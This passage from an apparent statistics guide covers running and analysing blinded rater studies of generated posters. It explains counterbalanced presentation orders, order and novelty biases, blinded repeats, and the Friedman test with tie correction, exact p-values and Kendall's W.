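Suppose people's long-run preferences for A over B have a standard deviation of half a point, and each person's differences vary around their own preference with a standard deviation of one point. The variances are 0.25 and 1, so $r$ = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. If rater 4 always prefers A and rater 3 always prefers B, $r$ is close to 1, and showing them more posters adds little information. If everyone has the same underlying preference and only the posters vary, $r$ is close to 0.

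A team seldom knows $r$ in advance, but it is probably higher for matters of taste, such as visual coherence, than for details that raters can check against a brief.

### One number per rater and variant

A simple remedy for rank tests such as the Friedman test is to reduce each rater's scores to one number per variant before testing. This doesn't require an estimate of $r$, and it is why the running example has 12 rows, one for each rater.

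The Friedman test compares the variants within each row and assumes that the rows are independent. If each rater repeated the same three scores for all nine prompts, a table with 108 rows would contain nine copies of each rater's scores. The test statistic would be nine times as large as with one row per rater, and the p-value far smaller, without any new information.

*SNR-Edit* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of summary to compare image-editing methods. Each of 38 people rated the results for 20 editing tasks. The researchers averaged each person's 20 scores, then averaged across people.

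The summary can be a mean or a median. In the running example, rater 2 has a median of 4 for both A and B. These scores, sorted from high to low, would produce that tie:

| Variant | Rater 2's nine scores | Median | Mean | Posters scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 3.89 | 9 of 9 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.89 | 5 of 9 |

Four of B's posters got an essential detail wrong, but the median does not reflect this. The mean uses every score and produces fewer ties, but it treats all steps on the scale as equal. With the mean, one extra point on one poster is also enough to put a variant ahead for that rater.

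The median makes no assumption about the size of the steps between ratings, and one unusual poster hardly affects it. The running example uses medians because they suit ordinal data and keep the arithmetic short. In a real study with nine or more prompts, the mean is often better because the team usually wants to detect occasional bad outputs. A third option, shown in the last column, is to count acceptable posters, which suits a scale with a clear pass mark. The team should choose a measure before it sees the scores, because different measures can give different winners.

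If a rater can't score B's poster for one prompt, the team should also leave out that rater's scores for A and C on the same prompt. Otherwise the score summaries for the three variants would cover different prompts.

### Prompts are a sample too

Reducing the scores to one number per rater avoids treating several scores from the same person as independent, but it also removes the differences between prompts from the analysis. A significant result then supports the claim that other people would prefer A for these nine prompts, but not for others, because the table doesn't show how much the result varies from prompt to prompt. Statisticians say that such an analysis treats raters as random and prompts as fixed.

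Clark pointed out this problem in 1973 for experiments on language. In Barr and colleagues' summary of the argument, words and sentences have quirks just as people do, so a result from one list of words may not hold for another. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that psychologists still seldom took the choice of materials into account. A typical experiment might use photographs of particular people to represent a whole ethnic group. Judd and colleagues show that ignoring variation among either the participants or the materials can seriously bias the analysis.

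A team can get a first idea of the variation between prompts by turning the table around. Each prompt becomes a row (statisticians call it a block), and each number is the mean of the 12 raters' scores for one poster. For the running example, the result could look like this:

| Brief | Details requested | A | B | C | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film night | 3 | 4.25 | 4.42 | 3.17 | −0.17 |
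| Yoga class | 3 | 4.17 | 4.25 | 3.08 | −0.08 |
| Jazz concert | 5 | 4.42 | 3.92 | 3.08 | 0.50 |
| Flea market | 6 | 4.25 | 3.42 | 2.92 | 0.83 |
| School play | 6 | 4.50 | 3.67 | 3.00 | 0.83 |
| Bicycle race | 7 | 4.33 | 3.25 | 2.75 | 1.08 |
| Book fair | 7 | 4.33 | 3.33 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| Blood donation | 9 | 4.17 | 2.83 | 2.92 | 1.33 |
| Science lecture | 10 | 4.33 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 1.67 |

A beats C on all nine briefs. If each variant were equally likely to win any brief, one of the two would win all nine only 0.4% of the time. A beats B on seven briefs, and under the same assumption a split at least that uneven would happen 18% of the time. The evidence that A would beat B on new briefs is much weaker than the evidence that it would beat C. The team can also run the Friedman test on this table, with the nine briefs in place of the 12 raters.

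In the table, A's lead over B is largest on briefs with many details and disappears on the two shortest, so the removed component may help mainly with detailed briefs. The average lead over all nine briefs is 0.78 points, but it would be about 0.46 if half of the real requests were as short as those for the film night and the yoga class. Nine briefs are too few to establish this pattern, but the team has good reason to check how long its users' briefs are.

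This second analysis has the opposite weakness. It treats the prompts as a sample and the 12 raters as fixed, so it can't show whether other people would agree. Requiring both analyses to be significant is sensible but doesn't fully solve the problem. In simulations, *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) found that either analysis alone could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. Requiring both still produced too many. An unusual set of prompts can make the analysis by raters significant while an unusual panel does the same for the analysis by prompts, even if the variants are equally good. Mixed models deal with this more directly by treating raters and prompts as samples at the same time.

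### Different prompts for different raters

Giving each of the 12 raters a different set of nine randomly drawn prompts can also help, because the study then covers 108 prompts with no extra work for the raters. Each rater's summary reflects both that person's taste and a separate sample of prompts, so the usual analysis by raters also supports a claim about prompts of this kind. Jiang and colleagues used a partial version of this design. They drew each person's 20 tasks at random from a pool of 80, so each task went to between nine and ten people on average.

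The team has to generate 324 posters instead of 27, which is usually cheap. The greater drawback is that no two people score the same poster, so the team can't measure how far they agree. If B's scores vary more than A's, the raters might differ in taste, or some might have had harder briefs. This is probably acceptable if the team mainly wants to know which variant is better. To find out whether B divides opinion, the team needs shared prompts. It could add two or three whose posters everyone scores, and leave those scores out of the main test.

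## How are variants hidden from raters and put in random order?

Raters may score a poster differently if they know which variant made it, or if they have just seen a much better poster. Teams therefore hide which variant produced each output, which is called blinding, and vary the order in which raters see the variants.

### How much it matters who made something

*"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured how much people favour a product they associate with the person asking. In Bangalore, interviewers showed 200 men the same music video on two identical phones and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. The interviewer said that one phone "uses my new player". That phone got 103 votes and the other got 41, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, while 56 men saw no difference.

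The preference for the interviewer's phone was strongest, at 5 to 1, when rickshaw drivers spoke to a foreign researcher through a translator. The study's university students, who are probably more like a typical rating panel, still preferred it by 49 to 25.

Dell and colleagues then made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. One student in 50 preferred the worse video when the interviewer had no connection with either, and ten in 50 did when she said that it used her player. Among rickshaw drivers, the number rose from four in 50 to 18 with a local interviewer and to 27 with the foreign one.

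Raters who hear "my new player" can infer that the interviewer made it and that it is new. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, tested the effect of newness separately. They asked 48 people to compare pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two products in each pair differed only in their appearance and in a label, "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" one, and participants rated the "new" search engine up to 7.1% higher.

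Biases this large can easily decide a small study. If two variants were identical and 12 raters favored the "new" one as strongly as the students favored the interviewer's phone, the result would be about 8 to 4. Raters should therefore not know which variant is the full system, which is the baseline, or which designs, if any, are by a human designer.

### Hiding the variants, step by step

1. One person, the key holder, gives every output its own random code, such as 4827, and keeps the list that links codes to variants. A single code for each variant isn't enough. If all of A's posters carry the letter K, a rater who likes the first two will expect to like the third.
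2. The key holder removes other clues, such as a file called "baseline_07.png", a web address that contains the variant's name, or hidden data in the file that identifies the software. If one variant adds a watermark, the team should switch it off or crop the same strip from every poster.
3. The team generates all the posters in advance. If the variants run live, raters may notice that one of them takes longer.
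4. Someone who doesn't know the key leads the session. Researchers call a study double-blind when neither the raters nor the session leader know which variant is which. A leader who knows may look pleased at a high score for A, or explain the scale again after a low one.
5. Every rater gets the same neutral instructions: "You will see posters for nine events. Please score how well each one matches its brief." The instructions don't mention a new system or what the team hopes to find.
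6. The key holder reveals the key only when all the scores are in and the team has decided which ratings are unusable.

A small team may have nobody who can lead a session without recognising the variants. In that case, the raters can work alone from written instructions.

People who helped build the system should not be raters, because they will often recognise its outputs. *PreviewDiff* (Subramaniam, Katz and colleagues, 2026) used nine raters who were unfamiliar with the research and did not know the aims of the evaluation. They chose between outputs from three methods without seeing the methods' names. Jiang and colleagues also hid the names of the image-editing methods they compared. They shuffled the 20 editing tasks separately for each person, and shuffled the outputs within each task.

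Raters may still wonder what a blinded study is for. Dell and colleagues note that people who get no obvious hints will guess the purpose and adjust their behaviour to fit. They also mention a suggestion from health research to ask about events and behaviour rather than opinions. For posters, this is another reason to prefer questions that raters can check against the brief, such as "Is the date correct?", which leaves less room for politeness than "Do you like it?"

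### What still gives a variant away

Blinding can't hide a recognisable style. If variant A always puts the title in heavy white capitals, raters will soon notice that some posters belong together. Mistakes can be just as distinctive. If a baseline misspells long words, raters can recognise its posters whenever they contain one.

The team can't remove these signs because they are part of what the raters are judging. But it can choose raters who have never seen the system's work and so don't know which style belongs to the variant the team favours. Colleagues who have watched demonstrations for months are a poor choice, even if they wrote none of the code.

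It also helps if the session leader ends by showing each rater one poster from each variant and asking, "These posters came from three systems. Which do you think is the newest, and why?" If all 12 raters guess blindly, about four will be right, and there is only a 2% chance that eight or more will be.

Raters' reasons for their guesses are usually more informative than the number of correct guesses. A rater may pick A because A's posters are the best, which doesn't suggest a leak, but a rater who says "I recognised the lettering from your website" has given a serious sign of one.

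### How one output affects the next score

Raters improve with practice and later tire, so if all of them see A first and C last, practice and fatigue affect the two variants differently.

The previous output can also influence a score in two opposite ways. **Contrast** makes an average poster look worse after an excellent one. **Drift**, which psychologists call assimilation or positive serial dependence, pulls a score towards the previous score, so the same average poster scores higher after an excellent one.

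Kim, Burr and Alais (2019), in *Attraction to the recent past in aesthetic judgments*, found that people rated a painting higher after a more attractive one than after a less attractive one. Each participant rated 40 landscapes and still lifes, drawn at random from a set of 100. Each painting appeared 20 times in random order, for a total of 800 ratings per person. The effect was strongest when the two paintings were fairly close in attractiveness, and it appeared whether people saw each painting for a second or a quarter of a second. According to the University of Sydney's *Beauty in the biased eye of the beholder* (2019), there were 24 participants, and Alais found the result surprising because many people expect the opposite.

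Alais, Burr and Carlson (2024), in *Positive serial dependence in ratings of food images for appeal and calories*, measured this effect with many more people. They had 359 people rate how appealing 150 foods looked, and 330 others rate how many calories the foods had. Everyone saw each picture three times. In both groups, the drift peaked at about one point on a slider where the average rating was about 50. A similar shift on a 1-to-5 scale would probably be less than a tenth of a point.

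To check that the drift was real, Alais and colleagues repeated the analysis with the next picture in place of the previous one. A picture people haven't seen yet can't influence their rating, and the apparent effect fell to between 0.1 and 0.2 points. People who rated the same picture less consistently also tended to drift more.

Another study, *Continuous aesthetic judgment of image sequences* (2018), found a contrast effect. People who rated single images at their own pace tended to give an image a lower rating when they had rated the previous one highly.

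Both effects can occur together, and their strength may depend on how similar the images are. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, had 50 people rate the beauty of 75 very different photographs from 1 to 7. The same people then rated all the photographs twice more, once in the same order and once in a new one. If the previous photograph affected ratings, they should have changed more when the order changed. The standard deviation of the changes was 0.87 in the same order and 0.90 in the new order, not a significant difference.

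Pombo and colleagues repeated the experiment with coloured ellipses, which people rated for how squashed they looked. This time the figures were 0.92 and 1.03, a clear difference. The next rating rose by 0.22 points for each extra point people had just given the previous ellipse, which is drift. It fell by 0.09 points for each extra point they had given that same ellipse in the first round, which suggests contrast with the shape itself. The task also differed, so similarity may not be the whole explanation.

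Three posters for the same jazz concert are much more alike than 75 unrelated photographs, so a team should expect some order effects, though probably small ones.

### What balancing the order can and cannot do

Suppose A deserves a score of 4, and B and C both deserve 3. Suppose also that each score shifts towards the previous poster's quality by 0.2 points for every point of difference, which is close to the figure for ellipses. The first poster for each brief is unaffected.

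If everyone sees A, then B, then C, B averages 3.2 because it follows A. C follows B and stays at 3.0. B and C are equally good but appear to differ because of their order. With contrast instead of drift, B would average 2.8 and seem worse than C.

If equal numbers of raters see each of the six possible orders, B and C both average 3.07 and A averages 3.87. B and C are equal again, as they should be, but A's lead shrinks from 1 point to 0.8. A balanced order spreads the drift fairly among the variants but doesn't remove it.

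Changing the order also can't remove effects of the whole set. *All set! Set effects on subjective ratings of various stimulus attributes* (Wagemans, Damiano and Van Geert) found, in ratings of 810 images by 1,839 people, that how people rated an image depended on which other images were in the set. If a team replaces a weak baseline with a strong one, A's average may therefore change even though A is the same. This makes scores from two studies with different variants hard to compare.

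### Three variants: use all six orders

The simplest approach is to have a computer choose a random order for each rater. This is much better than a fixed order, but with few raters the result can be uneven. If each of 12 raters gets one random order of three variants for the whole session, variant A will come first for four raters on average. It will come first for exactly four only 24% of the time, and for at most one or at least seven about 12% of the time.

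Counterbalancing avoids this by giving each variant each position equally often. Three variants have six possible orders, so 12 raters can be divided evenly, with two on each. It is better still if every rater moves on to the next order with each new brief:

| Raters | Brief 1 | Brief 2 | Brief 3 | Brief 4 | Brief 5 | Brief 6 | Brief 7 | Brief 8 | Brief 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
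| 1 and 7 | ABC | BCA | CAB | ACB | BAC | CBA | ABC | BCA | CAB |
| 2 and 8 | BCA | CAB | ACB | BAC | CBA | ABC | BCA | CAB | ACB |
| 3 and 9 | CAB | ACB | BAC | CBA | ABC | BCA | CAB | ACB | BAC |
| 4 and 10 | ACB | BAC | CBA | ABC | BCA | CAB | ACB | BAC | CBA |
| 5 and 11 | BAC | CBA | ABC | BCA | CAB | ACB | BAC | CBA | ABC |
| 6 and 12 | CBA | ABC | BCA | CAB | ACB | BAC | CBA | ABC | BCA |

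For every brief, each of the six orders goes to two raters. Each variant therefore comes first for four raters, second for four and third for four. It also comes directly after each of the other two variants for four raters.

Each rater sees each variant first on exactly three of the nine briefs. The second and third places are slightly less even because the six possible orders can't appear equally often across nine briefs. Twelve briefs would make them exactly even.

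Without this rotation, raters 1 and 7 would see A first every time. If they liked A more than the other raters did, the team couldn't tell whether the cause was their taste or the order.

The briefs also need a different random order for each rater. Otherwise everyone would judge the jazz concert while fresh and the science lecture while tired. The table gives the poster order for each rater and brief, so rater 1 sees the posters for brief 4 in the order ACB whether that brief comes second or last. Shuffling the briefs also makes it harder for raters to notice a pattern in which variant comes first.

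The first poster for each brief still follows a poster for another brief. A screen shown first with only the new brief gives raters a short pause and may weaken the influence of the last score.

### Four variants and the Williams design

Four variants have 24 possible orders, too many for 12 raters to cover. One shortcut is to start with ABCD and keep moving the first letter to the end, which gives ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each variant then appears once in every position, but B comes directly after A in three of the four orders and never directly after C or D. If A is excellent, B's ratings will regularly be raised by drift towards A's or lowered by contrast with A.

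A Williams design, named after the statistician E. J. Williams, solves this with four different orders:

| Raters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | A | B | D | C |
| 2, 6, 10 | B | C | A | D |
| 3, 7, 11 | C | D | B | A |
| 4, 8, 12 | D | A | C | B |

Each variant still appears once in every position, and it now comes directly after each of the other three once. With three raters on each row, B comes directly after A for three raters, after C for another three and after D for another three. As with three variants, raters should move to the next row with each new brief. Eight or 12 briefs work best because each rater then sees all four orders equally often.

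It is easier to see why the design works with the letters in a circle, so that A comes after D. In the first row, A to B is one step forward, B to D is two, and D to C is three. Each later row moves every letter in the previous row forward by one, which keeps the steps the same. Across the four rows, each size of step is taken once from each letter, so each letter comes immediately after every other letter exactly once.

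The same method fails for five variants. A row would need steps of one, two, three and four in some order. These add up to ten, which is twice around a circle of five letters, so the row would end on the letter it started with. Two starting rows solve this, such as ABECD and its reverse, DCEBA. Moving every letter one step forward around the circle, four times in a row, gives five orders from each starting row. Across the ten orders, each variant directly follows every other exactly twice.

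Twelve raters don't divide evenly among ten orders, so the team could recruit ten or 20 instead. It could also use ten briefs and rotate the orders so that every rater sees all ten orders. For each brief, two orders would still have one extra rater, which is a small imbalance.

(Three variants also have an odd number of letters, and the same method gives six orders. These are simply all the orders there are.)

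### One at a time or side by side?

Raters can see the posters for each brief one at a time or all together. Showing them together makes small differences easier to spot, and raters don't have to remember the first poster while looking at the third. But it also encourages raters to score each poster relative to its neighbours, so a mediocre poster between two bad ones may get a 4.

For scores on a fixed scale, the better default is to show raters one poster at a time, with the brief visible above it. This is closer to normal use, since people who walk past a poster in the street don't see alternatives next to it. It also makes labels such as "one essential detail is missing or wrong" easier to apply. For rankings and choices, raters need to see the posters together.

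Many studies nevertheless collect scores side by side. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' study saw the original image, the editing instruction and several edited versions together, then gave each version three scores from 1 to 5.

When raters see two posters side by side, the order on the screen matters instead of the order in time. Suppose raters prefer variant A in 30% of pairs and variant B in another 30%, and can't decide in the remaining 40%. If they choose the left-hand poster whenever they are unsure and A is always on the left, A wins 70% of the comparisons. If each variant is on the left half the time, each wins 50%.

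A fixed position also defeats the blinding, because raters soon learn that the poster on the left always comes from the same source. For three posters, the team can reuse the table of six orders, treating each order as the arrangement from left to right.

### Practice, breaks and session length

Practice posters let raters make their early mistakes on outputs that don't count. Pombo and colleagues included a practice check in their experiments with ellipses. People first saw a perfect circle rated 1, a half-squashed one rated 4 and a fully squashed one rated 7, then had to rate the same three shapes themselves. Although the task sounds easy, 8 of 50 people failed it in one experiment and 15 of 50 in another.

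Those experiments took place online, and Pombo and colleagues excluded the people who failed. A team with 12 raters can't spare several of them, but it can explain the scale again to those who fail and let them retry.

Three to five practice posters are probably enough. They should include a good one, a poor one and one in between, so that raters know what range to expect and don't give 5s too early. Their briefs should not appear in the main study. If the practice posters come from the variants under test, each variant should supply the same number, of about the same quality. Otherwise raters may start the main study already favouring one variant.

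In the running example, scoring 27 posters at half a minute each takes 13.5 minutes. With instructions and practice, the session lasts less than half an hour, and one short break is enough. In a study with 100 briefs, scoring alone would take two and a half hours, so the team should split it into several sessions or give each rater only some of the briefs.

The team should plan a break about every 15 or 20 minutes, between briefs, because a break in the middle of a brief would separate one poster from the two it competes with. This interval is a rule of thumb, and a trial run with one or two people will show whether it suits the task. If people speed up sharply towards the end or give long runs of the same score, the session is too long.

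### Blinded repeats

A blinded repeat is an output that appears a second time without any sign that it is a repeat. If a rater gives a poster a 5 early on and a 2 later, at least one of those scores is a poor measure of the poster.

*ScoreDial* (Tang, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that generates images with a requested level of some quality. In one study, 15 raters judged how slip-resistant tyres looked, on a five-point scale, without knowing which level the system had aimed for. The 40 images appeared in random order, eight of them twice, so each rater saw 48. A second study used the same plan for the translucency of soap, on a seven-point scale.

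Tang and colleagues decided in advance to exclude anyone whose two scores for the same image differed by more than two points on average. Nobody did, but the test was lenient for the tyres, because someone choosing among the five points at random would differ by 1.6 points on average and would usually pass.

In a side-by-side study of ScoreDial, each screen showed two rows of five images, one from ScoreDial and one from another method, and raters chose the row with the clearer progression. ScoreDial's row was on top in a random half of the pairs. Eight of the 40 pairs appeared again with the rows swapped.

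The swap makes it easy to detect raters who always choose the top row, because they pick a different method the second time. Raters who guess are harder to detect. To stay in the study, a rater had to choose the same method again in at least four of the eight repeats, and someone guessing at random would pass 64% of the time. Eight repeats are therefore better for measuring the consistency of the whole panel than for judging one rater.

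Raters may also remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Pombo and colleagues tested this by asking people to recall their ratings without seeing the photographs. They estimated that memory changed the spread of repeated ratings by only about 10% when a set contained nine or more images, but was a serious problem when there was just one. Repeats should therefore be separated from the originals by many other posters.

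In the running example, the team could repeat two of the early briefs towards the end, with each brief's three posters in a different order. This adds six posters, two from each variant, for a total of 33. The repeats show whether a rater who preferred A to B for a brief still does the second time, which later helps to separate random noise from real differences in taste. The main analysis can use just the first score for each poster, so that the repeated briefs don't count twice.

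### Why a dozen raters cannot rule out order effects

Twelve raters are too few to show that the order didn't matter, even if a test for order effects after the study is not significant.

Suppose six raters always saw A before B and the other six always saw B before A. The team could estimate the effect of order by comparing the average preference for A in the two groups. In the running example, the raters' differences between A and B have a standard deviation of 1.11, so the 95% confidence interval for the effect of order would extend about 1.4 points on either side of the estimate. An order effect larger than A's lead of 0.83 points could easily go undetected.

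Rotating the orders helps, because each rater then sees A before B for four or five of the nine briefs and B before A for the rest. The team can compare those two groups of briefs within each rater. If a rater's differences vary from brief to brief with a standard deviation of one point, and order affects everyone equally, the interval extends by

$$2.20 \times \sqrt{\frac{1/4 + 1/5}{12}} \approx 0.43$$

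points on either side. (The factor 2.20 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval with 12 raters.) Even if the estimated effect were exactly zero, a real effect of 0.4 points would be compatible with the data, and that is about half of A's lead.

A trial run with three or four people is even less informative, so a team should never go back to a fixed order just because a trial showed no order effect. If the team tests for an order effect in the main study, it should report the estimate with its confidence interval and call a non-significant result inconclusive.

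## How does the Friedman test work on the ratings?

The running example has one score for each rater and variant. Variant A has the highest mean (4.33), followed by B (3.50) and C (2.92). The Friedman test, which Milton Friedman published in 1937, measures how likely such a consistent order would be if the raters had no preference. It uses only each rater's ranking of the variants, so it suits ordinal data.

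### The null hypothesis

Rater 1 gave the scores 5, 4 and 3. If this rater finds the variants equally good, all six ways of assigning those scores to A, B and C are equally likely. The null hypothesis is that this holds for every rater. It doesn't matter which three scores a rater gave, so the panel can include both strict and generous raters.

Statisticians call this property exchangeability. *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* (Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues, 2017) explains that the hypothesis should take this form when one person supplies all the scores in a row, because those scores are not independent of each other. The rows must still be independent, and raters who discuss the posters while scoring them break this assumption.

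Exchangeability is a stricter condition than equal averages. Suppose a third of all raters give A and B the scores 2 and 1, another third give them 3 and 2, and the rest give them 1 and 3. Both variants receive equal numbers of 1s, 2s and 3s, so their averages are equal, but two out of three raters score A higher. With enough raters, the Friedman test would almost certainly give a significant result. Agresti and Pendergast (1986), in *Comparing Mean Ranks for Repeated Measures Data*, warn about such cases. A significant result means that raters tend to rank some variants above others, and those variants usually, but not always, have higher averages.

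### Ranking the scores

For each rater, the lowest score gets rank 1 and the highest gets rank 3. Tied scores each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Rater 2 gave both A and B a 4, so each gets 2.5, the average of ranks 2 and 3.

| Rater | Scores (A, B, C) | Rank of A | Rank of B | Rank of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
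| 4 | 5, 3, 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 4, 5, 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 5, 4, 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 4, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 5, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 4, 4, 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 3, 2, 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 5, 4, 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Sum** | | **32** | **22.5** | **17.5** |

The ranks in each row add up to 6, so the whole table adds up to 72. If the raters had no preference, each variant's expected rank sum would be 24. A's rank sum is 8 above that, B's is 1.5 below and C's is 6.5 below.

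### The test statistic

The Friedman statistic, $Q$, combines these three distances into one number:

$$Q = \frac{12}{nk(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j - \frac{n(k+1)}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters, $k$ is the number of variants, and $R_j$ is the rank sum of variant $j$. The squared distances are 64, 2.25 and 42.25, which sum to 108.5. With 12 raters and three variants, the fraction in front is 12 / 144, so $Q$ = 108.5 / 12 = 9.04.

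This number is slightly too low because of the ties. An untied rater's ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and their squared distances from the middle rank add up to 2. For a rater with a tied pair, they add up to only 1.5, so that rater can't push the rank sums as far apart. The usual correction divides $Q$ by

$$1 - \frac{\sum (t^3 - t)}{nk(k^2-1)}$$

where $t$ is the number of scores in each tied group. A tied pair contributes 8 − 2 = 6. Five raters have one tied pair each, so the divisor is 1 − 30/288 = 0.896, and the corrected statistic is 10.09. Ties are common on a five-point scale, so a team should check that its software makes this correction.

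### From the statistic to a p-value

If the null hypothesis is true and there are many raters, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. There are two here because the third rank sum follows from the other two, so the p-value is $e^{-Q/2}$, or 0.0064.

With only twelve raters, the chi-square curve overstates how often very large values of $Q$ occur, so p-values based on it tend to be too high. The curve has no upper limit, whereas $Q$ can't exceed $n(k-1)$, which is 24 here. Without ties, the true variance of $Q$ is $2(k-1)(n-1)/n$ = 3.67, slightly below the 4 that the curve implies.

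If three raters all rank three variants in the same order, $Q$ is 6, the maximum. Each rater can order the variants in six ways, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible arrangements. All three raters agree in six of them, so the true p-value is 6/216 = 0.028, whereas the chi-square approximation gives 0.050.

Iman and Davenport (1980), in *Approximations of the critical region of the Friedman statistic*, called the chi-square version "grossly inaccurate" for most common designs. They proposed converting $Q$ into an F statistic:

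$$F = \frac{(n-1)Q}{n(k-1)-Q} = \frac{11 \times 10.09}{24-10.09} = 7.98$$

With 2 and 22 degrees of freedom, this gives a p-value of 0.0025. Demšar (2006) recommends this version in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, and according to the documentation of IMSL, a statistics library, the F approximation is generally the best.

With three variants and a small panel, however, the F version can give a p-value that is too low. *An improved nonparametric test and sample size procedures* (Jan and Shieh, 2025) compares the approximations with exact results. For three variants, seven raters and a $Q$ of 8, the exact p-value is 0.016. The chi-square version gives 0.018, while the F version gives 0.006.

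The F version does better with more variants. Jan and Shieh reanalyse a cotton experiment that compared five levels of potash in three blocks of land. The chi-square version gives a p-value of 0.066 and the F version gives 0.020. The difference is also significant under the exact test, since $Q$ is 8.8 and the 5% cut-off is 8.533, according to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for the Friedman Test*.

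### The exact version

With 12 raters, a computer can calculate the p-value exactly. Under the null hypothesis, all arrangements of a rater's scores are equally likely, so the p-value is the fraction of arrangements of the whole table that give a $Q$ at least as large as the observed one.

In the running example, seven raters gave three different scores, which they could have assigned in six ways. The other five had a tie, which leaves three distinguishable ways. The total is

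$$6^7 \times 3^5 = 68{,}024{,}448$$

$Q$ is at least 10.09 in 333,900 of these arrangements, so the exact p-value is 333,900 / 68,024,448 = 0.0049. The program can add one rater at a time and track how many arrangements give each possible set of rank sums, instead of listing every arrangement.

A simpler program shuffles each rater's scores at random and recalculates $Q$, perhaps 100,000 times. It estimates the p-value as the share of shuffles in which $Q$ is at least as large as in the real data. In the running example, this estimate would usually be within 0.0005 of the exact value.

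| Version | p-value in the running example |
|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.0064 |
| Exact | 0.0049 |
| Jan and Shieh's improved F version | 0.0043 |
| Iman and Davenport's F version | 0.0025 |

All four versions lead to the same conclusion here, but they can disagree when $Q$ is near the cut-off. In the University of York's table for 12 raters, three variants and no ties, $Q$ must be at least 6.5 for significance at 5% and 9.5 at 1%. A $Q$ of 6.17 would therefore fail the exact test at 5%, but the chi-square version gives a p-value of 0.046, so even that version is not always the cautious one.

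For a panel this small, the exact version of the test is best. Printed tables are usually calculated for data without ties, so a team with tied scores should use software that computes the p-value by enumerating or shuffling the team's own scores. R's built-in Friedman test reports the chi-square p-value, not the exact one.

### Kendall's W: how consistent is the ranking?

The p-value depends on the number of raters as well as on how consistent their rankings are. Kendall's W removes most of the effect of panel size by dividing $Q$ by its maximum:

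$$W = \frac{Q}{n(k-1)} = \frac{10.09}{24} = 0.42$$

W is 1 if all the raters rank the variants in the same order without ties, and 0 if the rank sums are equal. The raters in the running example agree moderately. Most rank A first, but they disagree about B and C.

W is rarely exactly 0, even when nobody has a preference. Under the null hypothesis, the average of $Q$ is $k-1$, so the average of W is $1/n$. That is 0.08 with 12 raters but 0.33 with three, so a W of 0.3 from a panel of three is little evidence of agreement.

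Lee, Sun and Yoon (2026) report W next to the test results in *HOICraft*, which presents a tool for designing how people handle objects in virtual reality. To collect data for the tool, they had 20 people try five methods of operating parts of virtual objects, such as gripping the part with a particular gesture or just touching it. For each of 13 parts, participants chose between every pair of methods, then checked the resulting ranking and adjusted it if they wished.

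| Part | Kendall's W | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Globe | 0.54 | below 0.001 |
| Laptop hinge | 0.13 | 0.035 |
| Padlock dial | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| Padlock shackle | 0.03 | 0.713 |

The differences were significant for 11 of the 13 parts, but the strength of agreement varied among those 11. People largely agreed about how to turn the globe, but their shared preference for the laptop hinge was weak. Reporting only that both results were significant would hide this difference.

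The W needed for significance depends on the design. With 12 raters and three variants, the exact 5% cut-off of 6.5 corresponds to a W of 0.27, so a W of 0.13 would be far from significant.

W can also differ greatly between criteria. When participants scored five ways of turning a microwave dial, W was 0.40 for realism but only 0.01 for ease of use. They broadly agreed on which methods felt realistic but did not consistently find any method easier than the others.

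W is an effect size for the consistency of the ranking and has nothing to do with rating points. If every rater's average scores were 4.2 for A, 4.1 for B and 4.0 for C, W would be 1, even though such small differences might not matter to any user. (W also serves as a measure of agreement among raters, which is a separate use.)

### What ranking throws away

The test uses only each rater's ranking of the variants, so a rater who sees a tiny difference between two variants counts as much as one who sees a huge difference. For example, raters 7 and 12 have the same ranks, although rater 7 gave C a 2 and rater 12 gave it a 3. If rater 7 had given C a 1, $Q$ would still be 10.09.

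The Friedman test ignores the sizes of the differences between ratings, which is an advantage if the steps on the scale are unequal or if some raters use extreme scores more freely than others. But when those sizes are informative, the test discards that information.

With two variants, the ranks show only which one each rater preferred. The Friedman test is then equivalent to the sign test, which counts how many raters scored each variant higher. For this reason, Baguley calls it an "impostor" in *Beware the Friedman test!* and argues that it is an extension of the sign test. Textbooks often present it instead as the rank-based counterpart of analysis of variance (ANOVA), the standard test for comparing several means.

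Zimmerman and Zumbo (1993) simulated correlated scores from six kinds of distribution, for two, three and four variants. The Friedman test's power behaved like that of the sign test for all six distributions.

Statisticians express the loss as **relative efficiency**. An efficiency of 0.72 means that, in large samples, one test with 100 raters has about the same power as the other test with 72. van Elteren and Noether (1959), in *The asymptotic efficiency of the χ²-test for a balanced incomplete block design*, derived the Friedman test's efficiency compared with ANOVA when the data are normally distributed:

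$$\frac{3}{\pi}\cdot\frac{k}{k+1} \approx \frac{0.955\,k}{k+1}$$

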